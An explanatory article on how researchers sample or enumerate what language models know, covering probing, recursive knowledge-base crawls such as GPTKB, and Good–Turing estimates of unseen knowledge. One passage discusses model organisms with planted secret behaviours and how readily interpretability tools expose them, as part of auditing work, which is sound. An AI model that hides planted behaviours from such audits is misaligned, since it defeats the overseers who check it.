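# Enumerating what a language model knows versus sampling what it says

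## What it means to say that a language model knows something

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions fit an enormous collection of text. In the process, the network learns a good deal about the world the text describes. Nobody enters this knowledge by hand, and the model contains no list of it.

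One way to find out what a model knows is to sample it, by prompting it and collecting its outputs. The alternative is enumeration, which means trying to list everything the model knows, ideally from its internals and without guessing the right questions first. The difference matters most when someone has to show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent. Even a thousand unhelpful answers would not show this, but a complete list would, if anyone could produce one.

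Both approaches depend on what "knows" means. The word covers several things, and in practice a model can have one without another. Understanding how this happens requires some knowledge of how language models work.

### From prompt to next word

Most large language models today are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a full technical introduction to this type of network. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. From then on, the model keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which a stack of layers updates.

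Each layer makes two additions. Attention moves information between positions, so it can carry something about "France" to the end of the prompt, where the prediction happens. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector *h* at one position after layer *l* is

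*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + attention(*l*) + feed-forward(*l*)

After the last layer *L*, a normalisation step LN rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix *U* then turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

probabilities of the next token = softmax(*U* · LN(*h*(*L*)))

The network outputs only this distribution, and a separate step picks the token. That step can either take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls the random draw by dividing every score before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values favour the top token, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The chosen token is then added to the prompt, and the process repeats. The model's output therefore depends partly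 on settings and chance.

The weights stay the same for every prompt. The activations, which are all the intermediate numbers, including the residual stream, exist only while the model processes a particular input.

### Four senses of "it knows that Paris is the capital of France"

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this kind of fact through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that is very small by current standards. They put 15 countries into 15 prompt templates, so their figures are averages rather than results for France alone.

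In one sense, a language model knows a fact if the fact can be recovered from its weights. Lv and colleagues studied a matrix that determines what one attention head in layer 9 writes when it attends to a token. They applied this matrix directly to the embedding of a country name, skipping the layers in between, and converted the result into vocabulary scores. This recovered some of the correct capitals, so part of the country-to-capital table is stored in the weights, whether or not anyone asks about capitals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares such knowledge to a dispositional belief, such as a person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which persists even while they are asleep. He contrasts this with an occurrent state, which is active at a given moment and in a network would be found in the activations.

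**Decodable from the activations.** Researchers can run the prompt and apply the unembedding to the residual stream at the final position after each layer, not only the last. In GPT-2 small, the country's name becomes noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. Researchers often use a probe instead, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations. Both methods show what an observer can extract. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use".

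To test whether a model uses a piece of information in computing its answer, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. Lv and colleagues replaced the output of individual attention heads with an average over prompts about many countries and measured how far the correct capital's score fell. The two heads that mattered most both carry the country's name to the final position. The feed-forward layer at layer 10 then does most of the conversion from country to capital, by shifting the residual stream away from the country and towards the capital. Decoding that layer's output alone would miss this step, because the decoded output gives both the country and the capital a probability of about zero.

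A probe can also decode information that a model doesn't need for its task, so counting what is decodable can overstate the knowledge the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Three variables could be decoded from them: the nesting depth, a distance within the nesting structure, and the bracket on top of the stack, which is the one currently waiting for its partner. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the task, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined performance.

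The layer examined also matters. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models which continent a country is in. In early layers, a component of the activations already distinguished which country the question was about, but changing that component began to affect the answer only in later layers.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives a philosophical reason to consider how a model uses information, too. It adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which requires more than giving the right outputs but less than storing a fact explicitly, as a database does. Tacit knowledge requires a common cause, meaning that one internal mechanism handles all the prompts that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised each sentence separately might behave identically, but editing one sentence would leave the others unchanged.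 Budding cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then generated text in which walkers passed the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. She counts this as preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the model's internal representation of Texas and activated the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

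In one sense, a model knows a fact if it states it when asked. GPT-2 small gives the correct capital an average probability of 5.53%. Its final layer pulls confident answers back towards common words, and the model tends to continue with something safe such as "not". When Lv and colleagues suppressed this effect, the average rose to 25.93%. Current models can easily name the capital of France, but they can still hold a fact without stating it.

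The apparent gap between what a model knows and what it says depends on the decoding method and the number of samples. Greedy decoding would almost never choose a token with a 5.53% probability, yet 50 independent draws would include it at least once about 94% of the time. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a medical or biological term's identifier if at least one of 50 samples at temperature 1 is right. This criterion seems reasonable for long code numbers but would be useless for yes-or-no questions, which a model could pass by guessing.

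Whether a model seems to know a fact can also depend on how the question is worded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. A model *encodes* a fact if most of its gradable responses are right on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the passage the fact came from. It *knows* the fact if most responses are right on every one of four differently worded questions, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts unless they could reason before answering. Changing the definition alone therefore changes the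 total by a quarter or more, and both definitions rely on prompting.

Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a language model to know something. Fierro and colleagues review five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and find that most work on language models loosely treats knowledge as true belief, but omits the requirement that the believer also accept what follows from the belief. *Inside-Out* (2025) instead measures how well a model's scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. An inventory of a model's knowledge doesn't need to settle which definition is right, as long as it states which one its entries satisfy.

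### Concepts, facts and skills

A list of what a language model knows has to state what kind of thing each entry is. Paris is a concept, whereas "Paris is the capital of France" is a fact, which researchers commonly write as a triple of subject, relation and object: (France, capital, Paris). A list of concepts does not determine a list of facts. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition does not specify whether the system treats it as a belief, a goal or a supposition.

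A skill, such as long multiplication, is the ability to carry out a procedure, which philosophers since Gilbert Ryle have called knowing how. A model could state every rule of long multiplication correctly and still get the products wrong. Storing a list of products, however long, is also not the same as being able to multiply.

The methods differ in whether they can list concepts, facts or skills. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled directions from a learned dictionary, yield mostly concepts, whereas prompts that request triples yield facts. Skills tend to show only when the model is given a task. This limits what an auditor can conclude from a list. Finding a pathogen and a laboratory technique among a model's concepts shows that the model has the vocabulary, but doesn't show whether it could fix an experiment that had gone wrong.

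### Coverage and false positives

Whatever the items are, a method either reports each one or does not, and the model either knows it or does not.

| | Method reports the item | Method does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows it** | Found | Missed |
| **Model does not know it** | False positive | Correctly left out |

Coverage is the fraction of the model's knowledge that the method finds, calculated as found items divided by the sum of found and missed items. Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts about a town, and a method reports 300 items, of which the model knows 240. Coverage is 24%, and the other 60 items, a fifth of the list, are false positives. Anyone trying to prove that the model doesn't know something has to work with the items the method didn't report, where those it missed look the same as those it correctly omitted.

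A method for enumerating what a model knows is accurate if it reports what the model has stored, even when that is false. If training has left a model with the settled error that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a method that reports this error has described the model accurately. A date that the model makes up differently each time it is sampled corresponds to nothing stored. In practice, researchers usually check reported items against the world, because facts about the world are easier to look up.

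Sampling is prone to what Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call availability bias, because a benchmark of fixed questions can only measure knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. Reading the model's internals avoids some of that dependence on the designers, but it also turns up candidates for knowledge, like the bracket depths above, that an observer can extract and the model never uses.

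### The missing answer key

Filling in the table requires knowing what the model knows, and nobody knows that for a real model. Training data could provide evidence, but *LUMOS* (2026) observes that studies of outputs and studies of internals rarely check their conclusions against it. Even a full record of the data would not show exactly what the model knows, since a model does not retain everything it was trained on.

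Estimates of how much factual knowledge a language model can store don't identify which facts it knows. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter (weight). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined by that paper's estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter across studies.

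Researchers therefore use substitutes. One is to measure coverage on a subset where the answers are known, as Calderon and colleagues do. They took facts from Wikipedia and filtered them strictly for a single, unambiguous answer, so a high score is weak evidence of how much obscure laboratory knowledge a model has.

Giordano and Razniewski ask models for everything they know about 10,000 Wikipedia subjects and compare the replies with a reference collection averaging 110 triples per subject. The share of those triples that a model states is useful, but it does not measure coverage of the model's knowledge, because the collection includes facts the model never learned and omits others that it did. In their own check, a collection of 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information in a collection of 200. One control uses 100 subjects that do not exist, such as a Dresden underground railway,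 so any fact a model reports about them is a false positive.

Statistical estimation is another substitute. If repeated samples keep turning up new items, many more probably remain, and how often items repeat gives a rough idea of how many. The estimate covers only items that the model would eventually say in response to the prompts used.

The remaining option is to plant knowledge by training a model on an invented secret, then test whether a method finds it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets requirements for such models, known as model organisms, including that they show the planted behaviour reliably and keep the general abilities of the model they started from. Researchers then know for certain at least one thing the method should find, but it may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how readily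 interpretability tools expose a planted behaviour depends strongly on the behaviour, the architecture and the training method. Researchers usually add the behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model. More realistic training, which integrates the behaviour earlier, often produced models that were harder to interpret, so a method that does well on the usual kind of planted secret may do worse on knowledge a model picked up in ordinary training.

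## Asking the model: questions, lists and recursive crawls

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

An early way to sample a model's factual knowledge was to give it a sentence with a word missing. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues did this in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) with LAMA, a test they built from facts in existing databases and question sets. For most relations they wrote one template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". They filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the object. By their definition, a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it can complete "Dante was born in ___" correctly.

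The score depends on the template. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, a transformer from Google that fills gaps using the words on both sides. BERT's first choice was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___", but Microsoft, the correct answer, for "___ released the DirectX". They collected more templates by taking the words that link subject and object in Wikipedia sentences, and by translating templates into German and back. Accuracy was 31.1% with the hand-written templates, 34.1% with the best single template for each relation, and 39.6% with several templates combined. The model was the same throughout, so the hand-written templates had missed facts that it could supply. Both papers conclude that any prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

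A new template may bring out stored facts, but it may also just steer the model towards guessing common answers. In LAMA's questions about people's native languages, the answer is French more than half the time, and a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%.

Better templates don't reduce availability bias, because the test's author still chooses the questions. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Many of LAMA's facts came from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database, so that part of the test could find only the kinds of knowledge that Wikidata records. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a model choose its own relations, and the model produced 24,000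 statements about hobbies, for which Wikidata has no category.

Asking a model to describe its own knowledge is not a reliable way to find out what it knows. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows, and it replied that it doesn't "know" any. A list drawn from GPT-4.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, contains 1.2 million people.

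### How a crawl works

The researchers obtained that list with a recursive crawl, which uses the model's answers to form the next questions. Cohen, Geva and colleagues built an early version for GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023). They started with a seed entity, such as Alan Turing, and asked the model which relations apply to him. For each relation, such as "educated at", they asked for the objects, which gave triples like (Alan Turing, educated at, King's College). They then repeated the process with King's College as the subject.

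Cohen and colleagues took two precautions against errors. They asked about each relation in several wordings and kept only objects that at least two wordings produced. They also included in the prompt example questions that the model had previously got wrong, with "Don't know" as the answer. For triples one step from the seed, precision (the share of reported facts that are true) was 83.3% with the full procedure and 54.6% with a basic version that lacked these precautions. For graphs that extended two steps, the figures were 82.0% and 43.4%. They stopped at two steps, partly because of cost and partly because mistakes spread. If the model invents a person, the crawl then collects that person's invented birthplace and employer. They did not report coverage, because they had no complete list to compare with.

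Hu and colleagues simplified the procedure so that it could run on millions of subjects. Their method, GPTKB, has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a seed. They used Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945.
2. They prompt the model to return everything it knows about the subject as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
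3. The model sorts the objects of those triples into named entities, such as particular people, places and organisations, and everything else, such as dates and descriptions. Without this filter, early crawls ran off into translations and facts about words.
4. New named entities join a queue, and the crawl returns to step 2 with the next one in line. It therefore covers everything one step from the seed before it moves on to two steps.
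5. When the crawl stops, software merges duplicates. It combines relations with similar names, such as "instanceOf" and "isA". It treats two people as the same if they share a birth date, have very similar names and have 30% of their triples in common.

From Bush, the crawl reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

### GPTKB and its successors

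Hu and colleagues ran GPTKB on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and stopped the crawl ten steps from the seed. It produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, for $3,500 including trial runs. The total partly reflects the prompt, which contains the numbers 10 and 50. About 860,000 entities have exactly 10 triples, and another 66,000 have exactly 50.

To check precision, the researchers ran a web search for each of 1,000 entities and 1,000 triples and gave the top five results to another language model, which judged only whether the results supported the item. It verified that 74% of the entities existed, rated 9% plausible and could not verify 17%, including apparent inventions such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". It rated 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false.

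"Plausible" here means that the search results are consistent with a triple but do not state it. Such a triple could be an obscure fact that the five search results don't mention, or a believable fabrication, such as the wrong employer for a real chemist. The number of true triples in GPTKB could therefore be anywhere from about 31 million to about 93 million.

Two later crawls used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) revised the method and applied it to GPT-5.1. The last row of the table gives the results of automatic checks on 1,000 triples from each crawl. It omits the roughly 1% rated implausible in the first and third crawls.

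| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| **Triples** | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| **Entities** | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| **Duration** | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| **Cost** | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| **True / plausible / false** | 31% / 61% / 7% | 75.5% / 5.0% / 19.5% | 92.8% / 5.5% / 0.5% |

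Precision improved partly because the models were stronger. In a comparison on about 20,000 entities per model, web searches confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o. The checking also improved. An AI agent that could search the web checked GPTKB 2.0's triples, which probably left fewer of them undecided. People who examined 200 of these triples rated 94.5% true and 2% false.

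The size of a list depends on when the crawl stops and what counts as a separate entity, so the smaller size of GPTKB 2.0 doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 knows less than GPT-4.1. Earlier versions mostly identified an entity by its name. They would merge Munich the city with *Munich* the film, yet count "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" as two places. GPTKB 2.0 attaches a short description to each entity and uses a model to classify each new mention as an existing entity or a new one. With names alone, the same crawl would have listed 2.3 million entities instead of 1.6 million, and 365 members of the Eurozone instead of 30 (the real number is 21). More than half of the remaining entities occur only once in the list, which suggests that many others are missing, and statisticians have ways of estimating how many.

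The processing can also introduce errors that the model did not make. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from GPTKB v1.5 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For example, the crawl placed William McKinley in Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. Another nine had ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subjects. The last nine had a strange relation, probably because the software had merged relations that did not belong together. One of these gave the television series *Connections* a "method" called tt0078588, which is its identification number in the film database IMDb. The model had apparently stored a correct fact, and the clean-up attached the wrong relation to it.

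Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% accuracy of GPTKB v1.5 with the 90.2% that GPT-4.1 scores on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning. They take the gap as evidence that such tests overstate how accurate a model's knowledge is. The comparison is loose, since MMLU is multiple choice and a crawl requires the model to produce facts unaided. Still, a similar gap appears when the model writes prose. Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026) used a crawl to produce encyclopedia articles instead of triples. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims checked were true, 1.2% false, and 30.5% could not be settled.

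An auditor would usually care about one topic rather than all of a model's general knowledge. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a web tool for topic-specific crawls that lets users choose the model, topic, seed, language and stopping rule.

### Does a crawl end, and does it give the same list twice?

A topic crawl is small enough to run until the queue is empty. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran such crawls on ancient Babylon, the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German companies. They adapted the GPTKB prompts, instructing the model to return an empty list for anything off topic. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten runs on each topic finished within a few hours. The Babylon crawls found about 1,670 entities on average, and the sitcom crawls found about 163.

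Whether the Babylon crawl ended depended on the model. It ended after 960 entities with gpt-oss-120b and 737 with Llama 3.3 70B. It did not end with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 or Teuken 7B, and the researchers stopped those runs after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had listed 440,000 entities, most of them apparently invented. Some were made-up Wikidata IDs, and others were real but off topic, such as the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken extended the name of a Babylonian king one syllable at a time ("Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu"), and the crawl queued each longer version as a new entity. A long list can therefore reflect a fault in the crawl rather than extensive knowledge.

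Even the crawls that finished gave different lists each time. Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of entities in both by the number in either. The average overlap between two Babylon runs with identical settings was 0.33, which for lists of equal length means that they share half their entries. The sitcom and DAX crawls averaged 0.41 and 0.51.

Different wording explains only a small part of this. In one comparison, the first run had 1,060 entities that the second lacked, and only 152 of them had a near-identical counterpart in the second. More often, the second run lacked an entity because it had missed the one that would have led to it. One omission early in a crawl can therefore remove a whole branch. For example, the ancient king Tushratta was absent because nothing in the second run pointed to him.

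Giordano and Razniewski then varied the settings of the Babylon crawl:

- **Seed:** Starting from ten different entities, from King Hammurabi to the minor goddess Tashmetum, made no difference to the average overlap. The topic is so densely connected that any of these seeds leads to much the same region.
- **Temperature:** Raising it from 0 to 1 barely changed the overlap (0.32). The runs at temperature 0 already differed from one another, although that setting should in principle always give the same output.
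- **Language:** This had by far the largest effect. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, while the Italian one had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. The Italian, German and French crawls never finished, mainly because they kept adding longer names for things already listed, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

The overlap between runs was lowest for obscure entities. In the Babylon crawls it was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata. Keeping only what recurs gives a steadier list, and Giordano and Razniewski published triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This filter should remove many chance inventions, but it also removes rare knowledge. It would delete the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, which had seven triples in two of the runs and none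 in the other eight.

### Inventions that a model may believe

Officer K.I.T.T. XV is a false positive about the world, but he still belongs on a list of what the model has stored if the model represents him stably. Cohen and colleagues call anything a model states a belief, and use "knowledge" only for true beliefs. Hu and colleagues write that "belief base" would be as good a name for GPTKB as "knowledge base".

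Repeating a question helps separate a model's stable beliefs from one-off inventions. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar replies, 52 runs gave about 21 triples each. Together they contained only 79 different triples, each appearing in 14 runs on average. The model was evidently drawing on a fairly fixed set of claims, though no single reply contained them all.

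However, a model can give a stable answer without having stored it. In the *Beyond Questions* control with 100 non-existent subjects, GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. One subject was the "International Airport of Andorra", and a model could state every time that this is an airport in Andorra simply by reading the name. It could infer the location of a real university's law faculty in the same way, and a web search would then confirm the triple as true. Checking triples against the web therefore doesn't show whether the model had stored them or inferred them.

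### Omissions and refusals

Crawls also leave out many facts. With the GPTKB prompt, none of the 20 models in *Beyond Questions* stated more than 34.9% of the reference facts, although up to 92.8% of their statements were correct. The most precise model, GPT-5 Nano, covered only 8.9% of the reference facts. Coverage fell further when GPT-5.4 had to use a standard list of relations, from roughly a quarter of the facts with the open prompt to 11.7%.

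A model's answers also depend on the direction of the question. If a crawl lists A as the spouse of B, it should also list B as the spouse of A, but Ghosh and colleagues found both directions for only 16% of the spouse statements in GPTKB v1.5. They took 100 statements with no counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the right person in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and invented an answer in the rest. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that failures to recall encoded facts are especially common for obscure facts and for questions asked in reverse. Repeating a question can also fail to bring out the right answer. *Inside-Out* describes correct answers that a model never gave in 1,000 attempts, even though its internal activations favoured them.

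A model may also return an empty list even when it has learned facts about the subject. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 subjects. With more reasoning, it did so for only 15, and its coverage of the reference facts rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people but for at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it deliberately withheld facts about people, perhaps because safety training had discouraged it from discussing individuals.

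When the model returns an empty list, a crawl loses that entry and everything it could have reached only through that subject. An empty list is also hard to interpret. The first GPTKB crawl asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million entities, and half of the replies were empty. The prompt told the model to return an empty list if it did not know the subject or if the subject was not a named entity, and a refusal could look the same.

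The ambiguity is greatest for sensitive information, which developers often train models to withhold. Ghosh and colleagues searched the entries for the 1.2 million people in GPTKB v1.5 for contact details and found no addresses, two phone numbers and one email address. GPT-4.1 may not have learned such details, or it may have learned them and left them out. Ghosh and colleagues say that their result does not formally guarantee privacy, and they distinguish it from research in which attackers try to extract private data from a model.

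## Estimating what repeated sampling has not yet shown

Researchers who sample a model many times can count how often each item comes up and use those counts to help estimate how many items have not come up at all. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet trapped. The more species they have trapped only once, the more they have probably missed. In 1976, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used this reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models with a method called KnowSum.

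### Extrapolating from rare items

Suppose a researcher has drawn one sample of items and wants to know how many new ones a second sample of the same size would add. Let *n*(*s*) be the number of distinct items that occurred exactly *s* times in the first sample. The basic estimate is

new items = *n*(1) − *n*(2) + *n*(3) − *n*(4) + …

The formula assumes that each item appears at random at its own steady rate, on average λ times per sample. The chance that the first sample misses an item and the second finds it is e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−λ)). As a series, this equals the chance of seeing the item exactly once in the first sample, minus the chance of seeing it exactly twice, plus the chance of exactly three times, and so on. Adding this up over all items gives the formula, which can be used without knowing the individual rates.

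Looking further ahead is harder. If the second sample is *t* times as large as the first, the formula multiplies *n*(*s*) by *t* to the power *s*. With *t* = 100, one extra item seen three times would change the estimate by a million. KnowSum therefore uses the smoothed Good–Turing estimator, which shrinks these weights and ignores frequent items:

new items = *h*(1) · *n*(1) + *h*(2) · *n*(2) + … + *h*(*k*) · *n*(*k*)

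*h*(*s*) = −(−*t*)ˢ · P(*B* ≥ *s*)

Here *h*(*s*) is the weight given to items seen *s* times, and the estimator leaves out items seen more than *k* times. *B* is the number of successes in *k* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/(*t* + 1), and P(*B* ≥ *s*) is the chance of at least *s* successes.

With *t* = 1 and *k* = 2, *B* is the number of heads in two coin tosses. The chance of at least one head is 0.75 and the chance of two is 0.25, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25. If 100 items occurred once and 40 occurred twice, the estimator predicts 75 − 10 = 65 new items in an equally large second sample.

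KnowSum extrapolates much further, with *t* = 100 and usually *k* = 8. The first three weights are then about 7.7, −26 and 52. Even after smoothing, a few more or fewer items seen three times can change the estimate by hundreds.

### How many theorems does a model know?

Li and colleagues used KnowSum to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases nine models know. The method has five steps:

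1. **Query:** Send the same prompt many times at temperature 1. For theorems, they planned 30,000 queries that each asked for 20 names, including rare ones. For diseases, they planned 3,000 queries that each asked for 50.
2. **Verify:** Discard names that do not appear in outside references. These were Wikipedia and two mathematical databases for theorems, and the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue, for diseases.
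3. **Cluster:** Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. **Count:** Record how many distinct items occurred once, twice and so on.
5. **Extrapolate:** Estimate how many new items 100 times as much sampling would add, and add them to the number already seen.

The table gives the results for names containing the word "theorem" and for all human diseases.

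| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
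| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but only five of the 18 shares in the table fall in that range. Seven of the nine models had produced more than half of the theorems they were estimated to know, and Qwen2.5-7B had apparently produced every disease it knew.

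### What the totals measure

To test the estimator, Li and colleagues hid part of their data and predicted how many new items it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. Nobody has checked the method at *t* = 100, which Li and colleagues chose because the estimates had stopped growing by about *t* = 80. However, with *k* fixed, the formula levels off regardless of the data, so a plateau doesn't show that a model has run out of theorems.

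Some of the totals contradict each other. A broader count for mathematics included lemmas, laws and other named results as well as theorems, so it should be at least as large as the count for theorems alone. But for DeepSeek-V3 the broader total is 203 and the theorem total is 241, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash they are 478 and 515. Similarly, the total for Mistral-7B is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 for diseases of any kind.

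In another task, the models answered 340 biomedical questions, and the researchers counted the subject keywords attached to the questions each model got right. The estimated share seen was 12–14% for the models with *k* = 8, 15% for the two with *k* = 6 and 10% for the one with *k* = 10. The formula gives similar values (11.6%, 14.7% and 9.5%) for a sample from any model in which every item occurs exactly once, so these estimates provide little information about the models.

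The table's strangest result is that Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, appears to know six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unequal sampling could be part of the reason. Li and colleagues write that they queried every model 30,000 times, but the counts in their appendix suggest otherwise. Claude's four most frequent theorems each appear about 5,000 times, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each named the Pythagorean theorem about 30,000 times. Claude's most frequent diseases appear about 1,090 times, out of a planned 3,000 queries. Claude probably received about a sixth of the intended theorem queries and a third of the disease queries.

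Still, DeepSeek-V3 apparently received all 30,000 theorem queries, and its estimated total is only 241 theorems. By the broader count, its replies contained about 570,000 valid names but only 162 different ones, while Mistral-7B gave about 17,000 valid names, including 1,313 different ones. A model that lists the same famous theorems every time may be able to state thousands of others when asked about them.

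KnowSum therefore seems to estimate how many items one prompt would eventually draw out, which can be far fewer than the model has stored. This reading is supported by the fact that clearer instructions and a higher temperature both raised the estimates, although the weights, and so the stored knowledge, stayed the same. The items are also only names, and Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

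Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, draw a similar distinction for AI systems that search for new knowledge by generating and checking candidates. In their analysis, Good–Turing estimation measures the diversity of one batch of outputs, not the number of valid discoveries that remain. They also calculate that if the probability of the *r*th most common item is proportional to 1/*r*^α, with α greater than 1, collecting *D* different items takes a number of samples proportional to *D*^α. If α is 2, doubling the length of the list takes four times as many samples.

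### What silence proves

An auditor may care less about the total than about one particular item, such as a synthesis route that never appeared in any sample. Suppose a model reveals it with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance that *n* samples all fail to reveal it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

If 1,000 samples contain no hits, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 samples, the bound falls to about 0.03%, but a rate of 0.03% would still produce 300 hits in a million queries. Ruling out rates above one in a billion would take three billion samples without a hit. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a small sample without hits cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

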